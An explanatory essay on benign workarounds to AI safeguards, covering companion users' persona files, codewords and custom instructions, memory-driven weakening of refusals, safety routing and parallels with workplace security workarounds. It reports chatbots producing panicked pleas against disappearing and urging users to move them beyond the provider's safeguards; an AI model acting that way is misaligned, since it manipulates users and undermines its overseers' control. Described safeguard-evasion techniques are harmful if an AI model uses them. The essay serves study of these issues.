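# How ordinary users get around AI safeguards without meaning harm

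## What counts as a benign workaround

A benign workaround is a way of getting past an AI safeguard, knowingly or not, without meaning to harm anyone. A safeguard is anything a company builds into an AI model, or into the product around it, to prevent harm. The best-known workaround is the jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model break its rules. But people also get past safeguards while writing fiction, fixing software or talking to a chatbot they have grown fond of, and some never realize it.

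Over months of conversation, a user's chatbot may acquire a name, a sense of humour and a shared history with the user. The company then replaces the underlying model, and the replies become cooler and more careful. The user opens a new chat and pastes in a saved description of the old character. The replies become warm again and include endearments the new model would not use by default.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports similar accounts from interviews with 13 people who have AI companions. One interviewee keeps a statement the companion wrote about its own nature, "in case I need to remind him". This is a persona file, a document that describes a character, its manner and its history, which a user loads so that the model plays that character. Other interviewees copied long memory logs and instructions from one company's chatbot to another's, which is prompt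 carryover.

This user has probably got past a safeguard, since Lee and colleagues report that major AI companies now have policies against models proactively escalating emotional closeness, and the pasted file can bring the closeness back. The interviewee with the saved statement would dislike that description. This person rejected jailbreaks ("to me, that's like trying to hack it"), yet prompted the chatbot to return to an imagined safe room where the two could talk freely. Lee and colleagues list that prompt among the ways people keep guardrails from triggering. Their interviews record what people did and how they felt about it, but they did not test whether the model's refusals changed.

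### Safeguards and ordinary settings

The most familiar safeguard is the trained refusal, in which the company trains the model to decline certain requests. Refusing an acceptable request is called a false refusal. Filters are separate programs that check incoming and outgoing messages and block some of them. Safety routing automatically passes a sensitive message to a different, more cautious model. Permission prompts ask the user to approve the next action of an AI agent, a model that can do things like edit files or send email. Age checks decide which set of rules applies. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which may never apply to a teenager who borrows a parent's account.

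Many of a chatbot's rules are not safeguards. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, separates fixed rules from defaults that users can change. A user who asks for a realistic pirate voice overrides the default against swearing, as OpenAI intends. This is not a workaround, because the default concerns manners rather than safety.

An action can count as a workaround even if the tool's maker allows it, and the term doesn't imply wrongdoing. Some coding tools, for example, have a setting that turns off permission prompts. Using it breaks no rule, but it is a workaround because the prompts were there to prevent harm.

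### What goes into a reply

A user's text can affect a safeguard because of the way a chatbot produces its answers. The model does not carry the last conversation around with it. Each time the user sends a message, the product assembles one long input and the model generates a reply to the whole of it. The details differ between products, but the input usually contains:

1. the provider's instructions, which the user normally never sees;
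2. custom instructions, standing text that the user wrote once and that the product adds to every conversation;
3. saved memory, facts about the user that the product has stored and now adds to later conversations;
4. the conversation so far, including anything the user pasted into it;
5. the new message.

When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long to fit in full, the product shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know which parts the model can still access, which is one practical reason to keep a persona file.

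In OpenAI's format each message also carries a label for its source, and the label determines its authority. The company's fixed rules come first, then its system messages, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then the user's. Defaults that context alone can override come below all of these. Where two instructions have equal authority, the later one wins. (The format comes from the October 2025 version of the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 revision and mention no change to it.)

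In principle, then, a persona file can change a chatbot's tone but not its refusals. OpenAI goes further and promises that personalization in its own consumer products will never override anything above the lowest level of defaults. It also tells its models to resist users who try to confuse them into playing a different persona to escape the rules. The companion user pastes in text that may look much the same, but for an entirely different reason.

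The model learned the ranking in training and does not always follow it. The same network processes the persona file and produces the refusal, so the file can influence whether the model refuses. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully follow the Spec and that no training process can cover every context. Some of the influence is also deliberate. OpenAI wants its models to use context and user history to interpret a request, because a model that ignored both would be much less useful, but the same context can make a harmful request look reasonable.

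Safeguards outside the model have their own weaknesses. A text filter can only check the words it receives, and a permission prompt protects nobody if the user approves every request.

### Attack success rate

Researchers usually measure a weakened safeguard by its attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer:

attack success rate = (answers judged harmful) / (harmful requests sent)

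The term "attack success rate" comes from red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail. The word "attack" is misleading because the rate can rise with no attacker present. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), Guo, Guo and colleagues gave a chatbot the stored memories of a simulated user, Audrey, and sent it requests from AdvBench, a published collection of harmful prompts. The attack success rate was 1.4% without the memories and 5.8% with them. In their illustration, the version without memory refuses a malicious request, while the version with memory retrieves notes about Audrey's hiking, treats the request as a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

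Those memories came from everyday chats, and nobody had planted them to deceive the model. The test requests, however, were harmful by design, so the result shows that innocent background text can weaken a refusal, but not how often innocent users come to harm.

An attack success rate also depends on several choices that the percentage doesn't show. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that the rate is meaningful only relative to a threat model, a written account of who or what could defeat a protection, how, and with what result. Their threat model must specify what counts as an undesirable answer, which requests the test draws on, and the tester's working conditions. A judge, who may be a person or a program, then decides whether each answer meets the criterion, but is often a poor substitute for the expert ruling the researchers want.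 Their formal definition allows for a harmful request that the tester has not altered, the case that matters most for ordinary users.

How a study counts harmful answers can greatly change the rate it reports. Some studies send each request once, while others collect many answers to the same request and score only the worst. If a request has a 2% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each independent try, the chance of at least one harmful answer over 50 tries is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Because the same model could be reported at either 2% or 64%, comparing rates across studies usually proves little. The experiments by Guo and colleagues allow a more reliable comparison, since the versions with and without memory faced the same harmful requests.

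Even a well-measured rate leaves out the downsides of caution. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score of zero, and its users would have good reason to look for workarounds.

### Intent and outcome

Whether a person means harm and whether harm follows are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Harm results | No harm results |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm intended** | A fraudster gets a model to write a convincing message and empties a stranger's bank account. | A would-be intruder asks for help breaking into a company's network, and the model refuses. |
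| **No harm intended** | A user approves an agent's actions without reading them and loses a folder of work. | A novelist rewords a refused request and gets an ordinary murder scene. |

Benign workarounds fill the whole bottom row. Most of them presumably end as the novelist's does, but a well-meaning user can still cause harm, such as the loss of a folder. Computer security researchers reached the same view of office workers some time ago. In *Security Circumvention* (2018), Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri count as circumvention any workaround that at least partly defeats the purpose of a security control, and they say it can create serious risk whether or not the user intended it.

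They add that a workaround can leave an organisation worse off than if it had never installed the control. If an employer blocks certain websites and an employee reaches them through an outside network service, the employer still faces whatever risk the sites carried, plus the risk from the service's operator. Similarly, moving a chatbot companion to a new platform can give a second company a detailed record of an intimate relationship.

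The person harmed may well be the user. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) reviews the risks that chatbots pose to individuals, and covers only everyday users with no malicious intent and no interest in hacking. Some safeguards exist to protect these people. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. OpenAI wants the model to respond with concern and the details of people who can help, and treats a list of hardware shops as a failure. But the same user might have written a custom instruction months earlier, in a better mood, asking the chatbot to stop interrupting with crisis messages. If the model obeyed it, the user would get the list of shops.

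Some benign workarounds fit what product-safety law calls reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside a product's intended purpose that its maker could expect from normal human behaviour.

### Knowing, unwitting and standing workarounds

In a knowing workaround, the user sees the safeguard and avoids it. One participant in Lee and colleagues' interviews replaced "love" with a harmless codeword because the plain word tended to set off the guardrails. Rewording a request after a refusal is also a knowing workaround.

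In an unwitting workaround, the user never learns that a safeguard was there. A real Audrey would have no idea that her hiking stories had made the chatbot less likely to refuse. Interviews and surveys will tend to miss cases like hers, since people cannot report what they never noticed. Finding them takes a controlled comparison of runs with and without the memory.

A standing workaround is a setting or file that keeps a safeguard off. Two of the companion users wrote in their custom instructions that they knew the relationship was a simulation, so that reassurance accompanied every later message. Permission settings in coding agents can work the same way.

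Standing workarounds usually begin as knowing ones, but the user gradually stops thinking about them. Someone switches off permission prompts for an afternoon's harmless project, forgets, and starts a riskier project the next week under the same setting. A milder version of this happens even when the prompts stay on. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. This is approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers many similar permission prompts.

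### Why intent is hard to read

A model has very little evidence of whether a user means harm, and most of these difficulties would shrink if it could tell. OpenAI says the assistant can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation, intent or later use of the answer.

The wording of a request often fits several purposes. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive refusals, paired each question with a benign and a malicious scenario. One question asks how to make a fire without matches. In the malicious scenario for another, the person wants to learn about common network defences to get past them. A newly hired security engineer might need the same information. The study's instructions to human annotators include an "ambiguous" label for requests that could reasonably be read either way.

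A user's stated purpose is limited evidence that a workaround is benign. The companion users' disclaimers may be sincere, but an insincere person could type the same words. OpenAI instructs its models never to ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. When intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, they should assume the best and help.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help building a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre and asks for its volume in order to buy enough explosive. The model should refuse. In another, a user simply asks for the volume of a spherical bomb of that radius, and the model should give the answer, about 4.2 cubic metres, with a brief note about safety. The formula is in any school textbook, so this particular case matters little. But the refusal depends on a stated purpose, which anyone can leave out. If a student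 who had been joking and a person who was planning to build the bomb both deleted those few words, the model would receive identical requests.

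## Why well-meaning people get around controls at work

Employers had trouble telling helpful rule-breakers from dishonest ones long before chatbot companies did. If a nurse logs in with a colleague's password, the computer records the same event whether the nurse is covering a shift or stealing records. In *Circumvention of Security*, Blythe, Koppel and Smith (2013) argued that good people also get around controls, because they are trying to get their jobs done. They were rejecting the textbook view in computer security that only bad people break the rules.

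The three researchers and a colleague later collected nearly 300 cases from interviews, observation, surveys and published sources (Smith, Koppel and colleagues, *Mismorphism*). At one bank, employees routinely logged in as a dead colleague whose account had the right level of access. A senior professor gave a staff member the password to an account with a research funder. One hospital's record system would not let a doctor close the file of a patient at risk of blood clots without ordering a blood thinner, even if the patient was already taking one and a double dose could kill. The doctor got around this by ordering the second dose and then canceling the first, so the record briefly contained orders for both.

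The collection shows how varied workarounds are, but not how common they are. The researchers gathered cases to classify them, and many came from people who wanted to remain anonymous.

### A sensor and a styrofoam cup

Smith and colleagues explain these cases with a model from 1920s linguistics that separates what a speaker thinks, the words the speaker uses and what those words refer to. In their version, the three parts are a person's mental picture of who should be able to do what, the computer system's settings, and what people can actually do once the system is running. A mismorphism is a failure to carry something important from one part to another. The administrator's and the user's mental pictures may differ from each other as well as from the work.

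Their main example comes from a large hospital where clinicians used computers mounted on wheeled carts:

1. The administrator sees clinicians walking away from computers without logging out, which leaves patient records open to anyone passing.
2. The administrator pictures a safer ward, in which a computer logs its user out when the user leaves.
3. To get there, the administrator fits each cart with a proximity sensor and chooses how long the computer should wait.
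4. The sensors work, but clinicians have to step away all the time to examine a patient, read another device or speak to a colleague. They keep coming back to a login screen.
5. Some clinicians put upside-down styrofoam cups over the sensors, and the computers then register a user who never leaves.
6. Unless the administrator visits the ward and notices the cups, the new control looks like a success. In fact the records are more exposed than before, because the old timed logouts no longer happen either.

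The administrator thought people were leaving computers unattended out of carelessness, but they were often doing so as part of ordinary clinical work. The settings used on the ward were then based on that mistake.

Smith and colleagues call the result "uncanny descent", meaning that a stricter setting makes a system less secure. Relaxing a rule can also make a system more secure. A security officer at a pharmaceutical company suspected that executives were sharing their work passwords with assistants. He made the executives use the same password for work and for their own salary and benefits records, despite a standard rule against reusing passwords, and the sharing fell.

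A workaround can also spread to people who would never have started it. In *Agent-Based Modeling of User Circumvention of Security*, Kothari, Blythe and colleagues point out that a clinician who would not cover a sensor might happily use a cart whose sensor somebody else has covered. They began building a simulation of a ward, with frustrated users who look for workarounds and others who copy them. An early version predicted that a longer wait before logout might protect records better than a short one. They had not yet checked the simulation against the behaviour of real staff, so the prediction mainly illustrates their reasoning.

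One weakness of the mismorphism model is that almost any failed control fits it after the fact. Its developers say they were building a typology, not testing a hypothesis. The model is probably most useful as a prompt to ask, before tightening a control, whose understanding of the work is wrong.

### Minutes lost and harm avoided

An economist would put the clinicians' complaint more simply: the sensor cost them time every day, and the harm it prevented would mostly have fallen on someone else. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, applied this kind of reasoning to the security advice that ordinary internet users ignore. He argued that ignoring most of it was rational. A precaution is worth taking only if

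cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Everyone spends time on security precautions, usually every day, but only the few who would have become victims benefit. In phishing, for example, a fake website tricks people into giving up their passwords. Herley used an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours clearing up. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.2 minutes per person per year. Checking web addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year. Even if this stopped every attack, it would take about 164 times as much time as it saved.

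Herley was harshest about certificate warnings, the messages a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm. Nearly all of them concerned legitimate sites with faulty certificates, since criminals generally did without certificates and so triggered no warning. Users who clicked through had correctly learned that the warnings they saw were usually false alarms. A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it refuses a harmless request, and a user who meets many such refusals could reasonably conclude that they are usually false alarms too.

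Herley thought most of the advice did some good, and he added a note that he was not encouraging anyone to ignore it. His arithmetic has limits. The 0.37% estimate comes from a population where some people were already taking precautions, and the rate might have risen if they had all stopped. The 2.2-minute average is also a poor guide to the harm done to a victim who loses far more than ten hours. Herley stressed that for many attacks nobody knew the victim rate.

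A check can also be worthwhile for an employer but not for the employee who has to complete it. In an invented example, an office program asks an employee to justify sending files outside the company, which takes two minutes a day over 230 working days a year. Without the check, the employee would have a 1 in 200 chance each year of sending a confidential file to the wrong person, and the check always prevents this. The mistake would give the employee ten hours of extra work and cost the company $200,000.

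| | Yearly cost of the check | Yearly loss it prevents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| **Employee** | 460 minutes | 600 minutes ÷ 200 = 3 minutes |
| **Company** | $230 of working time, at $30 an hour | $200,000 ÷ 200 = $1,000 |

The company is right to want the check, but the employee, counting only personal time, is also right to want to avoid it. More training would not change either calculation. Limiting the check to the riskiest 5% of files would help a good deal, since it would then take the employee 23 minutes. That is still more than 3 minutes, but plenty of employees would put up with it.

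*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that people accept a certain amount of inconvenience for their employer's sake, and stop complying with security policies once the demands pass that threshold. It draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow such policies. The employees weighed the benefits and drawbacks for themselves, but also what they thought the organisation stood to gain or lose. Kothari and colleagues summarise the personal drawbacks as including physical and mental effort, embarrassment, missed opportunities and general hassle.

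If the budget exists, a pointless confirmation box uses up patience that the employee might have needed for an important control, even an unrelated one. Beautement and colleagues therefore advise employers to use the budget where compliance matters most. Herley similarly wanted security experts to retire old advice and rank what remained.

Seventeen interviews can show people's reasons, but they can't measure a budget or establish that one annoying control causes people to evade another. A later interview study, *Comply or die is dead*, covered 126 employees and again found that they saw security as conflicting with productive work. This makes the motive more believable, but the idea of a single shared budget remains a plausible account of what employees say.

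### Bar codes at the bedside

Koppel, a sociologist, had already studied workarounds in much more detail in hospitals that used bar codes to prevent medication errors. A nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband, and a computer compares both with the doctor's order. If something doesn't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can correct the mistake or override the alert and give a reason.

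Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They observed and shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital identify how its system could fail, and analysed a month of computer logs from four of the hospitals. They identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes, and judged none of the workarounds malicious.

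Some nurses skipped a scan or muted an alarm that might wake patients. Others kept spare copies of patients' wristband codes on doorframes, supply cupboards, clipboards or their own belts and scanned those. The computer accepted these scans, but they did not confirm who was in the bed. The causes were mostly ordinary: dead batteries, carts too big for the room, wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked, and medicine bar codes covered by labels reminding staff to scan them.

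According to the logs, nurses overrode the system for 10.3% of medicines and 4.2% of patient checks. Koppel and colleagues say these figures are not rates of workarounds, though people sometimes quote them that way. An override may be the only sensible response to a torn label, and some workarounds are logged as normal scans, such as when a nurse scans a wristband code on a doorframe.

Direct observation can catch workarounds that the logs miss. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*, observers who disguised their purpose watched 272 nurses give 5,793 doses and saw at least one workaround in 62.7% of cases. That is about six times the rate in the American logs, but the hospitals and definitions differ, so the gap can't be read as the number of workarounds the logs missed. The odds of a workaround were 3.6 times as high on the evening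 round as in the morning. Carelessness among some nurses would not easily explain this difference unless those nurses worked mostly evenings.

The bar-code systems were still worth having. In one year at four of the American hospitals, users apparently responded to 23,828 alerts by changing the medicine or the patient instead of overriding, according to unpublished data. Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm, so they could not weigh those catches against errors that the workarounds let through. They advised making the rule easier to follow than to get around, and continuing to watch how staff used the system, because every change would produce new workarounds. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a 2025 review, found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work could still easily undo the benefits.

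### Bypassed machine guards

A German study suggests that self-interest is not enough to make people comply with safeguards, since factory workers often bypassed machine guards meant to protect them. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), by Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, examined why workers in metalworking plants disabled the gates, covers and switches that keep hands away from moving parts. The study is usually cited for its finding that about 37% of protective devices had been bypassed.

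The full German report, available from DGUV, the umbrella body of the country's statutory accident insurers, gives "just under 37%" as the average of estimates by 940 people who filled in a questionnaire, not as a count of the devices. About 65% of the respondents were inspectors or workplace safety specialists, and the others were attending training courses. The figure includes both temporary and permanent bypassing. Safety specialists who worked in the plants gave a significantly lower estimate, just under a third. The project team considered a full count but ruled it out because the insurers' metalworking branch alone covered about 133,000 firms.

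The team also collected 202 detailed questionnaires about particular machines. Inspectors filled these in when they found a bypassed guard or when staff pointed one out, so the questionnaires help explain bypassing but don't measure how common it is. About 43% of the reasons given in answer to an open question in the larger survey concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform or higher output.

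DGUV's research institute ran another survey between 2020 and 2022, this time across all industries. DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* (roughly, "current figures on tampering") describes the 2006 study as having proved that over a third of devices were bypassed, and so turns an estimate into a measurement. The new figures are estimates too. The institute recruited 839 people, mostly safety specialists, through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media. On average, they put the share of machines with a bypassed guard at 27.2%, made up of 17.2% bypassed for particular tasks and 10% bypassed permanently. The fall from 37% to 27% is not evidence of progress, because one survey asked about devices in metalworking and the other about machines in every industry. (Most respondents did believe that bypassing had declined over the previous decade.)

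Permanently bypassing a machine's safeguard is especially dangerous because the next person to use the machine may not know about it. The same is true of a lasting workaround in software, such as a shared coding setup where a colleague has switched off the permission prompts.

More than half of the respondents, 50.8%, knew of a case where a supervisor knew about the bypassing. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, reports a statistically significant link between managers' tolerance of bypassing and more frequent bypassing and resulting accidents. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), an English news summary of the survey, puts injuries from bypassed guards at about 10,000 a year but doesn't show how the figure was calculated.

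Tolerant managers could well make bypassing more common. Koppel, Kothari and colleagues note in *Beyond Pleading With or Restricting Users to Achieve Cyber Security Goals* that office employees may learn workarounds during job orientation and that managers often reward them for the extra productivity. But in the German survey, the same people answered the questions about managers, bypassing and accidents, and a badly designed machine could explain all three answers. If workers can't clear a jam with the guard closed, they will open it, and a manager who needs the machine running will ignore it.

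Some evidence supports blaming the design. Hofmann (2022), in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, attributes most bypassing to machines whose protection doesn't suit the way people operate them, and safety engineers now have a method for scoring the incentive to bypass a guard. In the later survey, 63.3% of respondents named finding and fixing faults, which usually requires a view of the moving parts, as a task for which workers most often bypass guards. About 45% said that workers often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as safety gates, compared with about 15% for light barriers and similar devices, which get in the way less.

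Manufacturers sometimes set the example for bypassing controls. About a fifth of respondents (21.3%) said that a manufacturer's own staff had bypassed a guard while installing or servicing a machine, and a few reported machines that arrived with the parts needed to bypass the guard. A coding tool that comes with a setting for skipping permission prompts is similar, although the setting is documented.

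### From workplaces to AI products

The older research applies most directly to unapproved use of AI at work. An employee might paste a client's contract into a personal chatbot account because the company's tool is slow or refuses the job. Smith and colleagues would call this a shadow system, an unofficial route that people set up when the official one doesn't do what they need. Their examples include traders who turned text into images to get documents past a company's outgoing filters. The employer's tool may then have an excellent safety record, partly because the risky work has moved somewhere the employer can't see.

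The German figures show that unapproved use needs to be measured with care. In a survey, employees' reports of what they have done are not interchangeable with managers' guesses about what their staff do. "Unapproved" is also ambiguous, since it could describe a tool that the employer has banned or one that nobody has considered yet.

People evade controls that interrupt legitimate work, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI safeguards. It held for office logins, bedside scanners and factory guards, which have little in common technically, and there is no obvious reason refusals and permission prompts would be different. Uncanny descent probably carries over too. A stricter chatbot could make its users less safe if enough of them moved to a more permissive one, though the workplace cases don't show how many would. The case for the compliance budget is weaker. It would predict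 that false refusals on harmless questions make people less patient with a justified permission prompt later, but interviews about office security are weak evidence for that. Approval fatigue, by contrast, requires only repeated prompts of the same kind.

Managers' tolerance of workarounds matters for a programmer whose employer sets the rules for coding agents. It has no clear equivalent for someone using a chatbot at home, who has no supervisor to object.

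Rewording a refused request also differs from covering a sensor. It takes seconds, needs no equipment and usually carries no penalty, so people will presumably try it over much smaller annoyances. It can also improve the safeguard's decision by adding information, which covering a sensor never does. For example, a novelist who explains that the poisoning happens in chapter nine gives the model relevant and possibly true context. Some rewording therefore resembles a nurse correcting a faulty label more than a nurse bypassing the check by scanning a doorframe.

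Herley's arithmetic is poorly suited to some AI safeguards. It works for harms that are frequent and modest enough to average, such as an afternoon lost to a stolen password. A crisis message that irritates thousands of people and helps one of them stay alive would seem not worth showing if it were judged by the average time it saves or wastes, but few people would want to remove it for that reason.

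All of these accounts also assume that the person has noticed the control, as the clinicians had noticed the sensor and the machine operators the guard. Audrey, the simulated user whose hiking memories weakened a chatbot's refusals, represents people who haven't decided to get around a control, so neither making compliance more worthwhile nor supervising them more strictly would change what they do. The companion users whom Lee and colleagues interviewed knew about the guardrails but were not trying to save time. They took on the extra work of copying a long memory log from one chatbot to another to keep a particular character.

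## How users carry memories and personas past resets and restrictions

The companion users copied their memory logs because the character they knew had changed or vanished, usually after a product update. Most had met it on a general-purpose chatbot rather than an app designed for romance. Of the 43 people Lee and colleagues surveyed, 93% had used ChatGPT for the relationship, which meant OpenAI could at any time replace the character they were attached to. Only 23% had first turned to AI hoping to start a relationship.

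### GPT-4o and its replacement

OpenAI released the model GPT-4o in May 2024. Companion users liked its humour and spontaneity, although in April 2025 the company withdrew an update that had made it too flattering. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Its removal took place in stages:

- On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and took GPT-4o away from most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the old model back as an option.
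- On 2 September, OpenAI announced that it would soon introduce safety routing for some sensitive conversations.
- On 27 September, after strong reactions from GPT-4o's users, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that OpenAI was testing this.
- On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o.
- On 13 February, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business and education customers could keep it inside custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

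In its January notice, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's warmth. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, but that is still 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That share includes people who simply liked the model for writing.

Wu notes that developers could still reach an older, dated version of GPT-4o after February. But OpenAI also withdrew the later version, which people had been talking to in ChatGPT, from its developer service. A user with the technical skill to get GPT-4o back would have got the older version.

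Replacing a model is not in itself a safeguard, so somebody who pastes an old character into GPT-5 to recover its jokes isn't getting around anything. However, OpenAI also presented GPT-5 as an improvement on GPT-4o because it did less to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. When GPT-5 replies more coolly, a user can't tell how much of the change comes from that aim. Pasting in the old character may bring back the reliance along with the jokes.

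### Safety routing

Choosing the old model from the menu did not exempt users from safety routing. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) described a program that uses the conversation to choose between a fast chat model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI also planned to use this program to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". The company's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety rules more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

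The system that Turley (2025) described a few weeks later had a wider scope. It covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which for a person in love with a chatbot could mean most of the day's conversation. It also chose a model separately for each message, so GPT-4o might answer one, a stricter model the next, and GPT-4o the one after that. To a user who thought of the chatbot as a single character, their partner would seem to turn cold for one reply and then carry on as before.

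ChatGPT did not announce when it switched to a stricter model, though it would name the active model if asked, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The Decoder also reported one user's tests, in which harmless personal messages and questions about the chatbot's persona often went to the stricter model. Those tests don't show how often this happened to other people.

Some false alarms were almost inevitable because the conversations OpenAI was looking for are rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.03% of messages show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages (both figures are invented). In a million messages, it would correctly flag 270 and wrongly flag 9,997, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI acknowledges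 this problem when discussing its own measurements, which it compares to screening for a rare disease.

OpenAI had some evidence that GPT-4o handled these conversations worse. Clinicians compared replies to difficult conversations that suggested emotional reliance, and judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o. But OpenAI defined "undesirable", and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental health topics tested. The comparison supports moving a risky message to the newer model, but it doesn't show that the people who received those replies were better off.

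### What companion users do

Lee and colleagues began their study after seeing the backlash to GPT-5, and collected their data between October and December 2025, when safety routing was new. They used three sources:

- 41,867 entries (2,464 posts and 39,403 comments) from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with over 75,000 members;
- a survey that drew 502 responses, of which they kept 43 after removing spam and answers they found implausible;
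- interviews of 60 to 80 minutes with 13 people, 11 of them women.

A program sorted the Reddit threads by topic, and about a third of those it sorted concerned either reactions to model changes and limits or technical advice. Only 60 of the 2,000 threads were about automatic rerouting, but they had the most negative wording of any topic. Interviewees also described guardrails negatively. Three thought they were meant to protect companies from liability, not to keep users safe. A few people welcomed GPT-5, including a survey respondent who found the companion "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

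The practices that Lee and colleagues recorded could affect quite different safeguards:

| Practice | What it involves | What it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| **Memory documents** | Storing the character's history outside the product, ready for a new chat | The model's default tone and emotional distance |
| **Anchor phrases** | Repeating a familiar phrase to bring the character back after an update | The same defaults |
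| **Substitute words** | Avoiding a word that tends to produce a guarded reply | Filters and perhaps safety routing |
| **Protective custom instructions** | Stating in advance, for example, that the relationship is a simulation | Trained refusals and warnings |
| **Porting** | Moving the documents and instructions to another service | Any safeguard that the new service lacks |

The last column is an inference from how chatbots work.

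People kept memory documents in Google Docs or in Obsidian, a note-taking program, and recorded milestones, past discussions and details about both partners. To keep the documents short enough to use, they regularly cut old material, often with the chatbot's help. For three interviewees, the chatbot did most of the organising, and some chatbots wrote the documents. The chatbot also wrote one interviewee's custom instructions. A persona file may therefore be GPT-4o's description of a character it had been playing, written in the style the user wants to restore.

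Most of the interviewees used anchor phrases. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tie the personality to a stable place in the model's internal representation of language. A simpler possibility is that a phrase such as a shared joke shows the new model what tone the user expects, and may also match something in saved memory. One interviewee tried to get an anchor, "sunflower", into the data that Anthropic would use to train its model Claude, but nothing in the study indicates that this worked.

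Some custom instructions began as preferences, such as a request for more humour. People later added rules about how the companion should treat them, especially after a safety reply had hurt them. Users could end up with a standing workaround this way without ever deciding to oppose a safeguard.

Survey respondents reported using more of these strategies after a harmful model update and after joining a companion community. The increase after joining a community suggests that workarounds can spread among chatbot users, as they can among hospital staff. Someone who has noticed only that their AI partner seems distant can find other members' recovery guides on a forum.

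The interviewee who rejected jailbreaks but used the safe-room prompt, a woman over 65, may have distinguished persuasion from force. She was one of several participants who steered their companions with respect, negotiation and praise, much as they might treat a person. Reminding a partner of a room they had imagined together fits that approach, unlike using a trick prompt copied from a stranger. If a survey asked whether she had ever jailbroken a chatbot, she would presumably say no, and the researchers would miss what she did.

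### Moving to another service

The study describes six of its 13 interviewees as having moved a companion from ChatGPT to Claude, Grok, Le Chat, Gemini or a model on their own computer, with mixed results. The woman with the safe room found her companion on Grok "maybe a little less poetic", and a man who moved his to Gemini said he had to accept some difference.

Many users said that their companion had encouraged the move. The chatbots had produced messages expressing panic or a fear of disappearing, and some had generated requests for a memory document. Users often took such messages as signs of a self-preservation instinct, and the apparent vulnerability strengthened the bond. The messages are weak evidence of such an instinct, because a model playing a devoted partner tends to write what a frightened partner would say when the conversation is about replacing that partner.

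The effect on the user may be the same whatever the explanation. A person who believes a companion is begging for rescue has a much stronger motive to find a workaround than one who is annoyed by a warning message. ChatGPT was also generating text that urged users to go where OpenAI's safeguards would no longer apply, so an account of workarounds that considers only what users want would be incomplete.

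Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, found the same practice in a different set of about 800 Reddit posts, from five forums, about companions that had changed or ended. People tried to transfer a companion's "essence" through character summaries, exported chats, personality prompts and saved memories. Many of these users thought of the companion as separate from the model and the company. They saw a safety reply as the standard chatbot interrupting their partner, who was still there. On that view, a persona file helps the real partner return to the conversation and does not change what the model is allowed to do.

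Lee and colleagues conclude that people are unlikely to end these relationships when companies put obstacles in their way, and they question whether guardrails that restrict companionship are the best response. Their evidence for the first point is limited because they recruited mainly through active companion communities. The survey was open to people whose relationships had ended, but someone who lost interest when GPT-5 arrived had little reason to be reading those forums months later. The study therefore shows how determined some users are, but not what share of users gave up.

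### Few migration stories in the #Keep4o protests

By contrast, moving elsewhere was a minor topic in the posts collected by the two studies of the #Keep4o protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts on X from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and about 13% described depending on it for work, with some overlap, but few described moving elsewhere. Wu's larger collection has 61,846 posts in 38 languages and runs to the end of March 2026. Alternatives and ways to move were the main subject of 1,331 posts, or 2.3% of those clear enough to classify.

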